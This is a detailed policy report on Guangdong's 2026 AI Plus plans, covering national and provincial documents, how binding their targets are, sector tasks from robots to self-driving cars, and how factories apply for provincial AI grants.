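# Guangdong's AI Plus plan: bringing artificial intelligence into the industries of China's largest provincial economy

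## What Guangdong announced in 2026 and the national policy behind it

Guangdong, on China's southern coast next to Hong Kong and Macao, has the largest economy of any Chinese province, at 14.58 trillion yuan (about $2.1 trillion) in 2025. Its factories make smartphones, home appliances, electric cars and nine in ten of China's drones. In 2026 the provincial government set out to bring artificial intelligence into all of the province's industries under AI Plus (人工智能+), the national policy of applying AI throughout the economy, public services and government.

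Most foreign readers probably first heard of the plan through a press event in Beijing on 6 March 2026, when Guangdong's delegation to the annual session of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, opened one of its meetings to reporters. PR Newswire's press release *Guangdong aims to shoulder greater responsibilities* (2026) reports an audience of 277 journalists from 111 outlets, 61 of them foreign.

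Governor Meng Fanli said the province would deepen AI Plus applications across sectors and push AI into large-scale commercial use, as Baptista (2026) reported for Reuters in *China's Biggest Province Vows to Embed AI Throughout Economy*. Huang Kunming, the province's Communist Party secretary, who outranks the governor, promised to build new infrastructure faster, including large computing clusters. Qin Weizhong, the mayor of Shenzhen, said his city was speeding up the replacement of foreign chipmaking equipment, computing clusters and chip-design software with Chinese products, and he asked Beijing for stronger support in building a self-sufficient AI industry. He also wanted more China-led standards for AI and smart vehicles.

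None of these promises, as Baptista reported them, came with a target or a deadline. The figures Qin gave were for past performance: double-digit growth in 2025 in sectors such as AI, robotics and semiconductors, and a 43% share of Shenzhen's GDP for "strategic emerging industries", a much wider official category. The afternoon also covered subjects other than AI. A company-style release on Business Wire led with robotics, 6G and quantum computing, and China Daily reported that Meng promised to put the service sector first. Meng also argued that Guangdong was a good testing ground because it had more people, more businesses and a wider range of "application scenarios" than any other province. That last phrase, which recurs throughout Chinese AI policy, means concrete settings where a technology can be used.

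### The texts that make up the plan

Nobody published a document with the title "AI Plus plan" on 6 March. Guangdong's plan is a set of texts, and the most detailed of them came out a month later:

- **October 2025:** the manufacturing plan, an action plan for AI in manufacturing that runs from 2025 to 2027.
- **December 2025:** the province's proposal for its own 15th Five-Year Plan, for 2026 to 2030. According to *Guangdong outlines economic priorities for 15th Five-Year Plan period* (2025), it makes innovation the main driver of growth and instructs local governments to bring their industries closer to research.
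- **26 January 2026:** the governor's annual work report to the provincial congress, which he delivered together with the draft outline of the provincial five-year plan.
- **6 March 2026:** the statements in Beijing.
- **April 2026:** the April action plan (document Yue Ban Han [2026] No. 50), with 63 tasks.

The cities have programmes of their own on top of these.

Meng's *Report on the Work of the Guangdong Government* (2026), from January, already contained most of what the leaders said in March. It includes a passage on applying AI "across all regions, all sectors and at all times", a phrase repeated in the April action plan. Meng promised large models for individual industries, small ones for individual tasks, and centres to help developers adapt their software to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. He also promised innovation centres for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks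 of several steps with little supervision. Computing power, the capacity of data centres to train and run AI models, was to grow from clusters of ten thousand accelerator cards to clusters of a million. Meng also wanted AI devices for consumers, such as smart glasses, to replace existing products.

By the end of April the province had moved on to matching AI suppliers with customers. Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong hosts first AI application matchmaking conference in Shenzhen* (2026) describes an event on 27 April with 23 applications from more than ten sectors.

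### Where AI Plus came from

AI Plus entered the national government work report, the premier's yearly statement to the Congress, in 2024. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, turned the slogan into a programme, and in January 2026 Meng spoke of expanding and deepening the "AI+" initiative. Baptista dated the strategy's launch to March 2026, the day before the Guangdong meeting, which is about two years too late.

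The mistake is easy to understand because Premier Li Qiang had just presented the 2026 work report, which featured AI prominently. *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, highlights his support for smart devices, agents and open-source AI infrastructure. The Congress was also considering the draft of the national 15th Five-Year Plan in the same session. These texts raised the status of a policy that local governments had been working on for months.

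The central document remains the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (Guofa [2025] No. 11), usually known as the Opinions. The State Council completed it on 21 August 2025 and released it on 26 August, addressed to all provincial governments and ministries. It covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. In industry, it calls for AI at every stage, from design and pilot testing to production, service and operation. It also calls for all staff to have AI skills, for better industrial software, and for the use of AI to improve production processes. Separate paragraphs cover farming and services.

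The most widely quoted targets in the Opinions are for the adoption rate (普及率) of new-generation smart terminals, agents and similar applications, which should exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The Opinions give no figure for 2035, only a description of a country that has fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society".

The Opinions do not define the 70% rate, so it could be a share of people, households, firms or devices in use. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), is if anything looser than the English translation, because it adds "and so on" (等) after terminals and agents. Its examples of smart terminals include connected cars, AI phones and computers, home devices and wearables. On a generous count, China could get much of the way to 70% through ordinary phone upgrades, without any change in factories. This makes the best-known target of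 AI Plus a weak measure of what the policy is supposed to achieve in a manufacturing province.

The rest of the State Council's document covers the supply of chips, computing power, data, open-source software, training and finance. It also provides for national pilot-testing bases (中试基地), shared facilities where developers try an AI application under near-production conditions before factories adopt it. Guangdong had set up three of these by January 2026, by Meng's count. The National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning ministry, coordinates the effort, and each region is to adapt it to local conditions. The document specifies no provincial quotas or funding amount, which leaves provinces a good deal to decide.

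Guangdong published its manufacturing plan in October 2025, before the detailed national counterpart, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other national bodies completed that document on 25 December 2025 and posted it on 7 January 2026.

### What the national Five-Year Plan adds

The Congress approved the outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, six days after the Guangdong meeting. Three chapters of the outline, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), directly concern AI.

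Chapter 12 covers computing power, models and data. It treats computing power as infrastructure that the state plans nationally, with clusters at designated hubs and a nationwide system to monitor capacity and match it to users. Regions with suitable conditions may also build a moderate amount of capacity where users need a fast response. The planners want companies to build and run data centres on market terms, and they list government purchase of computing services and rental among the ways to meet demand. The state is also to lower what small and medium-sized firms pay for computing, which matters especially for Guangdong's many small manufacturers. The chapter backs both general-purpose models and industry models, which are AI models for one trade.

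The planners are more cautious than Guangdong about very large clusters. The chapter refers to assessing the case for them (论证) before building, and the outline's general rule is to build infrastructure moderately, never excessively, ahead of demand. Meng's million-card ambition has to comply with that rule.

Chapter 13 calls for the full implementation of AI Plus. It again includes the national pilot-testing bases, adds a service to help smaller firms go digital, and calls for government offices to deploy large models in a safe and orderly way. Chapter 14 sets out rules on algorithm filing, transparency, safety assessment, and risk management throughout an AI system's life. It also calls for work on who owns AI-generated material and who is responsible for it. The 70% and 90% adoption targets appear in none of the three chapters. Their only basis is the Opinions, which affects how binding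 they are.

### How a Chinese plan binds

For a national five-year plan, the Communist Party's Central Committee issues recommendations, the government drafts an outline from them, and the National People's Congress votes on it. Guangdong followed the same steps, with recommendations from the provincial Party leadership, a draft from Meng's government and a vote by the provincial congress. Under the national outline, each province must also submit its plan to the State Council's planning department, which checks that it fits the national one.

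Opinions and action plans rank lower. They are administrative documents, and no legislature votes on them. An action plan breaks an existing policy into tasks for government departments, usually with dates. The April action plan's number shows its rank, since "Yue Ban Han" marks a letter from the General Office of the Guangdong government. Such a letter directs officials but does not require private factories to buy anything.

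In March 2026, on the day it approved the outline, the Congress also passed the National Development Planning Law, according to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026). The law took effect at once and gives legal backing to the main national plans, as Caixin's *China Enacts Law to Codify National Development Planning* (2026) explains. *Two Sessions* (2026), by the research firm China Policy, describes the law chiefly as a transfer of power back to the central government from local governments and ministries, which used to adjust plans as they went along, often when a new leader arrived with a favourite project. This would leave Guangdong less room to depart from the national plan, but it would not make the province's own AI targets enforceable in court.

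Even in the national plan, most targets are anticipatory (预期性) rather than binding (约束性). Under chapter 62 of the outline, governments divide up and assign responsibility for binding targets and for tasks in public services, the environment and security. For anticipatory targets, and for industrial development in general, they are to create favourable policies, institutions and legal conditions and let results follow. The table of main indicators submitted to the Congress had 20 entries. The eight binding ones covered schooling, carbon, clean energy, air, water, forests, grain and energy supply. None of the 20 measured the use of AI. The closest was the share of core digital industries in GDP, which had an anticipatory target of 12.5% by 2030.

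So an official breaks no law if the factories in a district ignore AI. The pressure comes through the Party, which controls appointments and promotions. According to a commentary on the draft planning law by CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, a plan's main objectives, projects and reforms would count in assessments of governments at all levels. The outline requires every region to report its progress on plan targets to the Party leadership, provides for mid-term and final evaluations, and involves discipline inspectors and auditors in supervision. It also calls for assessments that differ from place to place, so mayors in Guangdong are not judged by a single national score for AI.

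This arrangement can get officials to act quickly, but it also gives them a reason to report good numbers. The Party leadership evidently sees the danger. China Policy's *march* covers a campaign, running to mid-2026, for a "correct view of political performance". Its targets include formalism, short-termism and data manipulation. An adoption rate without a fixed definition is easy to inflate, and the governments that report it often have the most to gain from a high figure.

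### The province

Guangdong had nearly 128 million permanent residents at the end of 2024, more than any other province. Services make up 58.3% of its output, but its policy focuses mainly on manufacturing, and Meng's report lists electronics, machinery, chemicals, textiles, furniture, toys and ceramics among the traditional trades to upgrade. The province makes 40% of China's industrial robots and 80% of its service robots, and it has 76,000 industrial enterprises above designated size (those with yearly revenue of at least 20 million yuan). Its GDP rose 3.9% in 2025, compared with 5% nationally, and the added value of those larger industrial firms rose only 3%. Meng nevertheless set a growth target of around 5% a year to 2030, with 4.5 to 5% for 2026, and acknowledged that meeting the first year's targets would be "no easy task". The reasons he gave were untapped domestic demand, weak investment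 momentum, gaps in the industrial system, an innovation system that delivers too little, and old sources of growth that have not yet been replaced. For 2026 he wanted industrial growth of about 5.5%, nearly double the 2025 rate, with AI as a "core engine" of manufacturing.

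## What the April 2026 action plan asks for

The General Office of the Guangdong government published the action plan on 22 April 2026, three months after Meng's work report. The plan sets out the province's AI policy for particular trades and machines. The Hong Kong Trade Development Council's *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan for AI-Powered Development Across All Scenarios* describes the plan's 63 tasks as covering seven areas and its aim as making Guangdong a national leader in the integrated use of AI.

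The seven areas are scientific research, farming, traditional industries, emerging industries, services, governance and public welfare. The State Council's Opinions have six, and the differences suit a manufacturing province. Guangdong split industry into traditional and emerging, gave farming and services their own headings, and dropped the headings for consumption and global cooperation. The province still used the State Council's six fields in September, at its second conference to match AI suppliers with customers. The organisers presented 15 model cases and more than 400 requests from users under those fields, Wang Meisu (2026) reported from Guangzhou in *打通场景、数据、产业链，广东让AI技术“跑入”千行百业*.

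Alongside its tasks, the plan lists ten kinds of support, including computing power, data, open source, talent and funding. Some of this support draws on existing policy. For example, the plan promotes one-person companies, in which a single founder uses AI to do work that used to take a staff. Guangdong already had a three-year plan for such companies, dated 16 March, which Newsgd's *Guangdong rolls out action plan to speed up development for AI-powered OPCs* describes as the first of its kind from any Chinese province. That plan offers qualified people from Hong Kong, Macao and abroad a fast track for permits. Guangdong had also had AI measures for transport since January, covering road monitoring, emergency dispatch and travel services, according to a short notice from GMT8 Press, *Guangdong* (2026).

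The 63 tasks vary widely in size. Some concern routine factory work, while others concern laboratory research in areas such as brain-computer interfaces, chips modelled on nerve cells and computing in orbit. The number of tasks started or finished would therefore be a poor measure of how far AI has spread through the economy.

### Factory work: food, toys, textiles and electronics

In food, toys and textiles, the tasks centre on quality inspection and flexible production. Inspection usually combines cameras above the line with a model trained on pictures of good and faulty items to pick out the faulty ones. Flexible production means a factory can switch between small orders without long stops to reset its machines. Both suit Guangdong's smaller exporters, whose orders are often small and change with the season.

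The wording for electronics is broader. The newsletter of Hong Kong's trade office in Guangdong, GDETO (2026), summarises the task as embedding AI in the whole manufacturing process, from research and design through pilot testing to production and management. This covers nearly everything an electronics company does, so a factory manager would learn little from it about what to buy.

An older provincial document is more useful here. In April 2025 the office that coordinates Guangdong's AI and robotics policy issued *“人工智能+”应用场景（第一批）* (2025), a first list of application scenarios. It covers 30 types of use in manufacturing, education, health care and safety, ten of them in manufacturing. For makers of resistors, capacitors and inductors, it describes a model that links the mix of materials and machine settings to the performance of the finished part. The model proposes a better recipe, estimates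 what share of parts will pass, and adjusts the settings during production. For chip designers, the list suggests using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to arrange the circuits on a chip. Other models would predict power use and signal delay, and help engineers write the code that describes the hardware.

A software company could start work from a description like that. The departments in charge of each sector were also told to open up such scenarios and publish good examples. Publishing a list of jobs for AI requires little of a government, and suppliers can see from it where demand may lie. Beijing evidently likes the method. In June 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission included lists of AI scenarios among 41 practices from trials in Shanghai's Pudong district, Shenzhen and Xiamen that it was promoting more widely (GDETO 2026, 12 June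 issue).

### Robots, mines and software

Guangdong wants AI used in every stage of robot production. It also names technical problems to work on: interaction between robots and people, planning and decision-making, generative models, and whole-body control of humanoids, which means keeping a two-legged robot balanced while it uses its arms. GDETO also reports that the plan calls for fitting algorithms more closely to hardware.

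This is a research agenda, and it leaves open where the robots would work. In a national notice of 8 June 2026, MIIT and the body that oversees central state-owned companies asked for real workplaces where humanoid and four-legged robots could train, such as production lines, warehouses, restaurants and rescue sites. According to GDETO, each site must have a clear goal, well-understood working conditions, a high degree of standardisation and a plausible economic case. A user or a robot maker is to lead a consortium for each site, with model developers, parts suppliers and research institutes. A Guangdong company with a humanoid to test would probably get more practical guidance from this notice than from the province's plan.

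The plan also covers mining. Guangdong is better known for phones and appliances, but its north and west have mineral deposits. The plan calls for AI and big data in exploration, extraction and ore dressing, the step that separates valuable mineral from waste rock. It also promotes networked sensors in mines, unmanned mining equipment and driverless haulage vehicles, according to GMT8 Press. Unmanned mining is one of the more concrete tasks in the document because it is easy to check whether a mine uses driverless vehicles.

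Under the software task, developers are to rebuild conventional software around AI and produce a chain of tools that assists with every stage of programming, from working out what the user needs to generating, testing and verifying code. GMT8 Press reports that the province also supports operating systems based on open-source HarmonyOS for robots and other devices. HarmonyOS is the operating system of Huawei, the Shenzhen telecoms and electronics group, and other companies can build on its open-source version without a licence from a foreign supplier. So this task promotes a particular technology as well as the general use of AI, much as Meng's January promise of help with Huawei's Ascend chips did.

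Satellites and brain-computer interfaces are among the plan's more speculative areas. The plan asks satellite and rocket companies to work closely with AI companies on spacecraft, payloads and space-based computing, GMT8 Press reports. For brain-computer interfaces, which read signals from the nervous system to control a device, it calls for new algorithms and low-power computers that imitate the brain. It also supports developing peripheral devices, according to *Guangdong Unveils Action Plan to Boost Advanced AI, "AI +" Brain-Computer Interface* (2026), published by a metals-industry news site.

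### Cars that drive themselves in traffic jams

The passage on cars shows most clearly how far a province's power extends. A Level 3 car drives itself under set conditions and hands control back to the driver when those conditions end. At Level 2, the driver must always supervise. More than 60% of new passenger cars in China have Level 2 functions, according to the ministry figure cited in *L3 autonomous driving takes to city streets* (Ma, 2026).

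Guangdong wants large-scale use of intelligent driving, building on the electric-car industries of Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Internet Info Agency (2026), a news service, translates the main clause as support for carmakers "in applying through established procedures" for Level 3 market access and road trials. GMT8 Press writes that the province encourages them to "actively seek" the same approvals. The second version sounds more energetic, but in both, carmakers still need someone else's approval.

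National ministries make that decision. Under the consultation draft of the trial rules, *关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知*, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security first select eligible manufacturers with models ready for mass production and test whether those models qualify for the market. Models that pass can then go onto public roads, but only within limited areas of the trial cities. The draft covers Level 3 and Level 4, the next step up. It also requires host places to have suitable policies, infrastructure and safety management, which a provincial government can help provide.

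MIIT granted the first Level 3 approvals on 15 December 2025 to two models from carmakers in Chongqing and Beijing, so Guangdong's carmakers missed the first batch. According to eHangzhou's *China grants market access to first batch of L3 autonomous driving models* (2025), the Chongqing sedan may drive itself at up to 50 kilometres an hour, in a single lane, in congested traffic on highways and urban expressways. For now, it may do so only on approved stretches of road in Chongqing. An official named Liu, at the Equipment Industry Development Center, told Ma that this was explicitly not a broad liberalisation and that access would start with small, specific applications.

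National rules therefore allowed far less than "large-scale application" when the province wrote the phrase. Guangdong has more say over testing. The plan promotes mutual recognition of tests between regions, so that companies need not repeat them in each city. It also calls for trials and commercial services across the Greater Bay Area, which joins nine Guangdong cities with Hong Kong and Macao. The province's 2026 plan for the business environment, which Internet Info Agency reported in early February, had already backed road tests in Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hengqin, a development zone next to Macao, and the mutual recognition of results and licences.

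### What the verbs commit anyone to

Chinese officials pay attention to the verbs in a plan. When "build" or "reach" comes with a figure, superiors can check the result. "Promote" (推动) and "support" (支持) commit a department to some effort without fixing a result. "Encourage" (鼓励) leaves it to companies to act first, and "explore" (探索) usually means nobody yet knows how to do it.

The tasks above mostly use the middle group, with some research verbs for the newer technologies:

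| Task | What the plan wants | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 cars | Support or promote applications for access and road trials | Carmakers, then national ministries |
| Humanoid robots | Tackle control, planning and interaction problems | Robot makers and laboratories |
| Electronics | Promote AI in every stage of manufacturing | Manufacturers and software suppliers |
| Mining | Develop sensor networks; promote unmanned equipment | Mine operators |
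| Software | Promote the rebuilding of older software; support systems based on HarmonyOS | Software and device companies |
| Satellites | Support cooperation; speed up research | Space and AI companies |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Develop algorithms, chips and devices | Laboratories and device makers |

The accounts by GDETO, GMT8 Press and Internet Info Agency give no number or deadline for any of the seven. The plan's title has no end date either, which is unusual among related plans. The manufacturing plan runs to 2027, the plan for one-person companies to 2028 and the June plan for AI in research to 2030.

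Other governments have been more willing to give figures. Chongqing's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025) commits the city to an adoption rate above 70% by 2026, a year ahead of the national target, and above 80% by 2027. Guangdong's own 2024 measures on AI aimed to raise the province's total computing power by 50% between 2025 and 2027, according to the summary accompanying *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Within the province, Dongguan's *东莞市加快建设“人工智能+”城市实施方案（2026—2030年）* (2026) repeats the April plan's "all domains, times and industries" wording and attaches targets to it.

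Guangdong was not necessarily less serious than Chongqing. An adoption rate of 80% means little if adoption isn't defined, and a province can choose the direction and leave its cities to commit to the figures. The drawback is that nobody can fail a task such as "promote AI in electronics manufacturing", and an official who succeeds has no good way to prove it.

It is harder to tell which departments are responsible for the April plan's tasks. Chinese plans often name the department in charge in brackets after each task. For example, *深圳市宝安区推动人工智能赋能产业创新发展的若干措施* (2026), from Shenzhen's Bao'an district, uses brackets to assign its opening measures, on core technology and training grounds for robots, to the district's science and technology bureau. News summaries tend to cut such brackets, so the absence of departments from summaries of the April plan is poor evidence that the plan assigns none.

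The Bao'an measures also show that official encouragement can come with money. The district "encourages" companies to build robot training grounds and set up joint laboratories with universities, and promises "a certain amount of support" (一定支持) after a review. Companies know whom to ask, but still have to find out how much they might get. The April plan works at a higher level, and firms have to look to separate programmes for subsidies.

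### Safety, and what the province leaves to Beijing

The April plan follows the State Council in calling for "secure and controllable" (安全可控) technology. The Opinions list the phrase among general principles such as forward planning and open sharing, but give no test for whether a product meets it. Officials use it for two different worries: that an AI system will cause harm or leak data, and that a foreign supplier or government will cut off something the system needs. Support for HarmonyOS addresses the second worry but does little about the first, since a robot running Chinese software can still injure someone.

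The plan's firmest provision on physical danger covers cars, and it is firm because a national approval process backs it. The plan treats food and drugs mainly as a field where regulators could use AI in their supervision. That may well improve inspections, but it does not set rules on how food and drug companies may rely on AI in their own plants. Those companies still answer to the ordinary regulators.

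The goals of promoting AI and keeping it safe come into conflict over data. AI suppliers need records from inside factories, but Wang notes that companies are reluctant to share industry data because it involves privacy and trade secrets. Provincial officials can build a marketplace for data, but the limits on what may be traded there are mostly national. Several laws can apply to a single product. The draft rules on car trials, for example, cite the laws on road traffic safety, cybersecurity and data security, along with special provisions on vehicle data.

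Developers of public-facing generative AI models have to register them under national rules, and Guangdong had 194 registered large models by September 2026, by Wang's count. National guidelines for AI agents came out on 8 May, about two weeks after the April plan. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with the planning commission and MIIT. A University of Hong Kong note, *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026), describes them as a top-down text with 19 priority scenarios, including energy, farming, transport, health care, courts and banking. It contrasts them with the bottom-up framework for agents that Singapore published in January.

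There is a good case for this division of labour. A car that is safe enough for Chongqing ought not to face a different standard in Shenzhen, and a company selling agents would not want 31 provincial rulebooks. But ordinary industrial uses fall into a gap between the national rules for models and the approvals for particular products. Examples include a vision system that misses a loose part on a toy or a driverless truck that encounters a worker in a quarry. The plan's passages on factories and mines promote these systems, but their failures have to be handled under product and workplace law, most of which is older than the systems.

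### A sector plan with numbers: AI in scientific research

On 8 June 2026 Guangdong issued a separate plan for the first of the seven areas, research. It came from the science and technology commission of the provincial Communist Party committee, so the Party took the lead on this one where the government's General Office had handled the April plan. The document has 19 tasks and runs from 2026 to 2030. Zhong Zhe (2026), in *广东印发AI赋能科研省级专项方案 打造全球人工智能赋能科学研究前沿阵地*, lists its targets for 2027:

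- at least 10 landmark results in basic theory, shared technologies and software tools
- at least 5 foundation models for particular scientific fields
- at least 30 demonstration scenarios for AI in research
- at least 10 demonstrations of industrial use
- services to at least 150 "innovation entities", a term that takes in companies, universities and institutes

For 2030 the plan gives no figures of this kind, only the ambition to make Guangdong a global frontier for AI in science.

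The tasks fall into four groups: key technologies, applications, shared foundations and the wider research ecosystem. The first group includes work on how large models function, causal inference (telling causes from correlations) and making models interpretable and robust. The stated purpose is to make scientific conclusions easier to verify. The commission also wants energy-efficient AI chips designed for research and proposes to "explore" a platform that combines quantum computers with supercomputers.

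The applications cover seven fields: basic science, life sciences, materials, oceans, manufacturing, weather, and philosophy and the social sciences. The plan links several of them to specific places, with drug discovery at Guangzhou's International Bio Island, materials at Songshan Lake in Dongguan, and ocean research at Tangjiawan in Zhuhai. In materials, the commission wants a closed loop in which computer simulation generates candidates, AI selects from the results, and experiments test the choice and feed data into the next round. It also supports "autonomous laboratories" at institutions able to build them. These would form a hypothesis, run the experiment, analyse the result and plan what to try next.

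The manufacturing part is closest to the April plan's concerns. It calls for AI tools in chipmaking and electric cars, and for models that handle the physics of fluids, electromagnetism and vacuums so that engineers can simulate a product before they build it. GDETO adds that the models should get better at reading process documents, inspection images and video from factory floors. If that work succeeds, makers of inspection systems would be among the first to benefit.

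The commission plans shared scientific datasets, models that work across disciplines and a dedicated research network. The network would connect supercomputing, AI computing and general data centres, including the national supercomputing centres in Guangzhou and Shenzhen and the data-centre cluster at Shaoguan, in the north of the province. A special task force under the commission is to coordinate the departments. It may hand out projects through an open call (揭榜挂帅), in which the government posts a problem and any qualified team can bid to lead the work. The supporting measures also include standards for judging the accuracy of models and research on ethical risks.

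These numbers let people check at the end of 2027 whether the province has five field-specific models. But the targets are loosely defined. No outsider can say in advance what makes a result "landmark", an institute could count as "served" after a single login to a shared computer, and the thirty demonstrations could be working laboratories or just opening ceremonies. All five targets count things that the organisers can produce or designate themselves, and none measures whether scientists reach results faster, which is the action plan's purpose.

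The accuracy standards could matter more than any of the five. If laboratories actually used them, outsiders could judge the models for themselves. But the standards are among the supporting measures, and Zhong's account gives no figure or date for them.

### From the text to the factory

The April plan is good evidence of what provincial officials wanted in the spring of 2026. They listed humanoid robots, self-driving cars and Huawei's software ecosystem separately, alongside toys and textiles. The plan is also a fair guide to the methods they chose, which were lists of scenarios, shared data and computing, and help for companies seeking national approval. Evidence of delivery has to come from other sources, and the follow-up on data shows a large gap between what officials wanted and what was delivered.

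Wang says many companies have a use for AI but cannot find the data, get it released or put it to work. Guangdong's response is a group of platforms for high-quality datasets called Wanshu (湾数, "Bay data"). Wang says the platforms began by matching the needs of 13 leading companies in more than 50 AI scenarios. They are supposed to handle public, industry and company data at every step, from supply, checking and labelling to trading and use. Officials had therefore acted on one of the ten supports within five months. However, they started with large companies, and Wang's article describes small manufacturers as the ones without technical teams or the money to develop models.

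Li Shuhao, the head of Tec-Do, which sells AI marketing tools to exporters, told Wang that smaller firms had shown limited interest in the first half of 2026 and clearly more in the second. Li, who has a product to sell, attributed the change to better AI agents and did not mention the plan.

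## How a factory gets public money for AI

The main provincial grants that cover part of a Guangdong factory's AI costs come from a special fund, which the industry department manages under rules written in 2025. The manufacturing plan of October 2025 sets out what the province hopes to achieve with this and other support.

### The manufacturing plan

The General Office of the Guangdong government issued the manufacturing plan on 21 October 2025, and officials presented it at a press conference in Guangzhou the next day. They want the province to be a globally influential demonstration zone for AI in manufacturing by 2027. *Guangdong unveils three-year AI manufacturing plan* (Li and Zheng, 2025) lists the plan's four strands: the supply of industrial AI, its spread through factories, a support system, and better access to inputs such as funding. Qu Xiaojie, a deputy director of the industry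 department, said at the press conference that Guangdong had factories in all 31 of China's major manufacturing categories and accounted for about an eighth of the country's manufacturing.

The plan favours electronics, smart home appliances, cars and robotics, industries in which the province is already strong. For these it calls for "several" industry models, along with small models for single tasks, industrial datasets and agents, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Guangdong's AI manufacturing plan targets over 20 billion yuan investment by 2027* (2025).

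Models and datasets appear together because training an industry model requires records that most factories keep in separate systems, if they keep them at all. A developer combines data on machines, production settings and quality standards into a training set. The model learns from this set to spot defects or suggest better settings, and the developer uses results from the production line to train it further. For appliance makers, the province's April 2025 list of application scenarios includes adjusting the settings of moulding and welding machines so that refrigerator doors seal properly.

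The plan supports national pilot-testing bases in cities such as Shenzhen and Dongguan. GMT8 Press reports that it also backs training grounds in Guangzhou and Shenzhen to supply data and check results. The plan calls for provincial centres and "industrial model supermarkets" for factories that don't know what to buy. The centres would help them choose products and try out uses.

The national "AI + manufacturing" opinions, which followed in January 2026, set more numerical targets. According to the Chinese text, they call for three to five general-purpose models in deep use in manufacturing, 100 high-quality industrial datasets, 500 typical application scenarios and 1,000 benchmark companies by 2027. These are national totals, with no share assigned to Guangdong. The two policies are otherwise similar. The national ministries want both the "industrialization of intelligence", meaning a stronger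 AI supply industry, and the "intelligentization" of existing industries, in CSET's translation. Guangdong's grants are split the same way, between firms that develop industrial AI and factories that use it.

### Whose 20 billion yuan?

The best-known figure from the October press conference is "over 20 billion yuan" (about $2.9 billion) for AI by 2027. Shenzhen Government Online's headline and opening sentence describe it as money Guangdong aims to put into AI under the plan, which sounds like a public budget.

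The last paragraph of the same article describes the money more narrowly, as funds that companies and investment vehicles owned by the province have earmarked for AI projects under a five-year programme to double their investment in manufacturing. So the 20 billion is mainly what state-owned enterprises intend to invest, not a grant budget, and the article does not count private investment in it. The period ends in 2027, but the article gives no starting year, so some of the money may have been committed before the plan existed. The article also doesn't separate new factories from company takeovers or software purchases.

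A private factory cannot apply for a share of this money as it would for a subsidy, but it could benefit indirectly, for example by supplying a state-owned company or taking one on as a shareholder. The 20 billion yuan would pay for 2,500 of the largest grants described below.

The state-owned companies also hope to help the related industry grow past 100 billion yuan. That target is separate from Guangdong's provincial guidance fund, which has the same headline figure. A guidance fund (引导基金) invests government money in companies, usually alongside other investors, in exchange for shares. The manufacturing plan calls for provincial funds of this type to steer capital towards AI. This could suit a young robot maker with shares to sell, but a furniture factory that wants cameras on its production line probably has little to offer such a fund and would do better with a grant.

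### Where the grants come from

The grants are based on an earlier document, the province's 2025 policy measures for AI and robotics (Yuefuban [2025] No. 6). Those measures were in force by 19 April 2025, when provincial officials issued the list of application scenarios to implement them. The industry and finance departments then wrote detailed rules for the grants, and the industry department invited cities to propose projects.

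Guangdong's Department of Industry and Information Technology issued an advance notice on 31 July 2025 and the formal notice on 20 August. According to the advance notice, the money comes from a provincial special fund for priority tasks in manufacturing. The formal notice, 广东省工业和信息化厅 (2025), *关于开展2026年支持推动人工智能赋能新型工业化标杆项目入库的通知*, sets the conditions for entering the 2026 project pool. A project pool (项目库) is a list of vetted projects that officials can draw on when they divide up the budget, but being listed does not guarantee payment.

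The call for projects came two months before the manufacturing plan. In the plan, the province promises selective funding for industrial agents, and the department was already taking applications for it.

### Who can apply

Under the formal notice, AI companies, research institutions and manufacturers registered in Guangdong can apply, except those in Shenzhen, which has its own budget arrangements with Beijing and may run a similar scheme. Applicants need clean tax and credit records and must have had no major safety, quality or environmental accident in the past three years. Each applicant may normally submit one project a year. Joint applications are not allowed, and only one company from a corporate group may apply. In principle, the project must not already have received money from a provincial special fund.

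The two kinds of project have different tests:

- **Developing industrial AI.** AI companies and research institutions can apply with an industry model or an "application solution", which the department also calls an industrial agent. They must own the intellectual property, have at least three signed contracts, and show that the product is in use in at least three industrial settings.
- **Using AI in a factory.** Manufacturers can apply with a system for design, production, maintenance or the supply chain. The technology must be advanced for the industry and must have clearly improved output, quality, costs or profits.

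The second category includes defect detection, production scheduling, warnings of machine failure and demand forecasts. A factory doesn't need a large language model to qualify. The application form has a yes-or-no box for large models, and the list of accepted technologies includes older methods such as machine learning and computer vision.

The department also "encourages" applicants to use Chinese-controlled AI technology. On the form, applicants state who made the computing chips, which country any underlying model comes from, and which computing software the project runs on, with Huawei's CANN and Nvidia's CUDA given as examples. None of this bars a factory that uses Nvidia chips, but reviewers will see the answers. The notice contains no scoring scale, so applicants can't tell from it how much the answers count.

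### From finished project to payment

The first condition is that the project must already be finished. For the 2026 pool, a project had to start no earlier than 1 July 2022 and finish by 31 July 2025, with all invoices and payments inside that period. The advance notice was also dated 31 July 2025, so a project started in response to it could not qualify in that round.

A manufacturer must then quantify the project's annual cost savings, improvement in capacity or product quality, increase in work done per unit of time, and additional annual revenue. It must also report how many full-time jobs disappeared after the project, which the form lists under "social cost".

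The revenue figure is weak evidence of what AI achieved. The department defines it as revenue after the technology came into use minus revenue before. If a large customer doubled its orders in the same year, the increase would count as a benefit of AI. Changes in the share of good parts are more convincing because they are closer to what an inspection system does. A new supplier or a better machine could still affect them.

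From there, an application goes through these steps:

1. The company files online and sends paper copies to its city's industry bureau, with an accounting firm's audit of the project spending, contracts, invoices, bank statements, and proof that the system works.
2. The city checks that the project is genuine and the costs are eligible. It sends the province a list of recommended projects in order of priority.
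3. Provincial experts compare the projects, and officials make on-site checks of at least 30% of those that pass.
4. The department decides which projects to support and how much to pay, taking into account the city's recommendations, the experts' results, the year's budget and how well earlier money was used.

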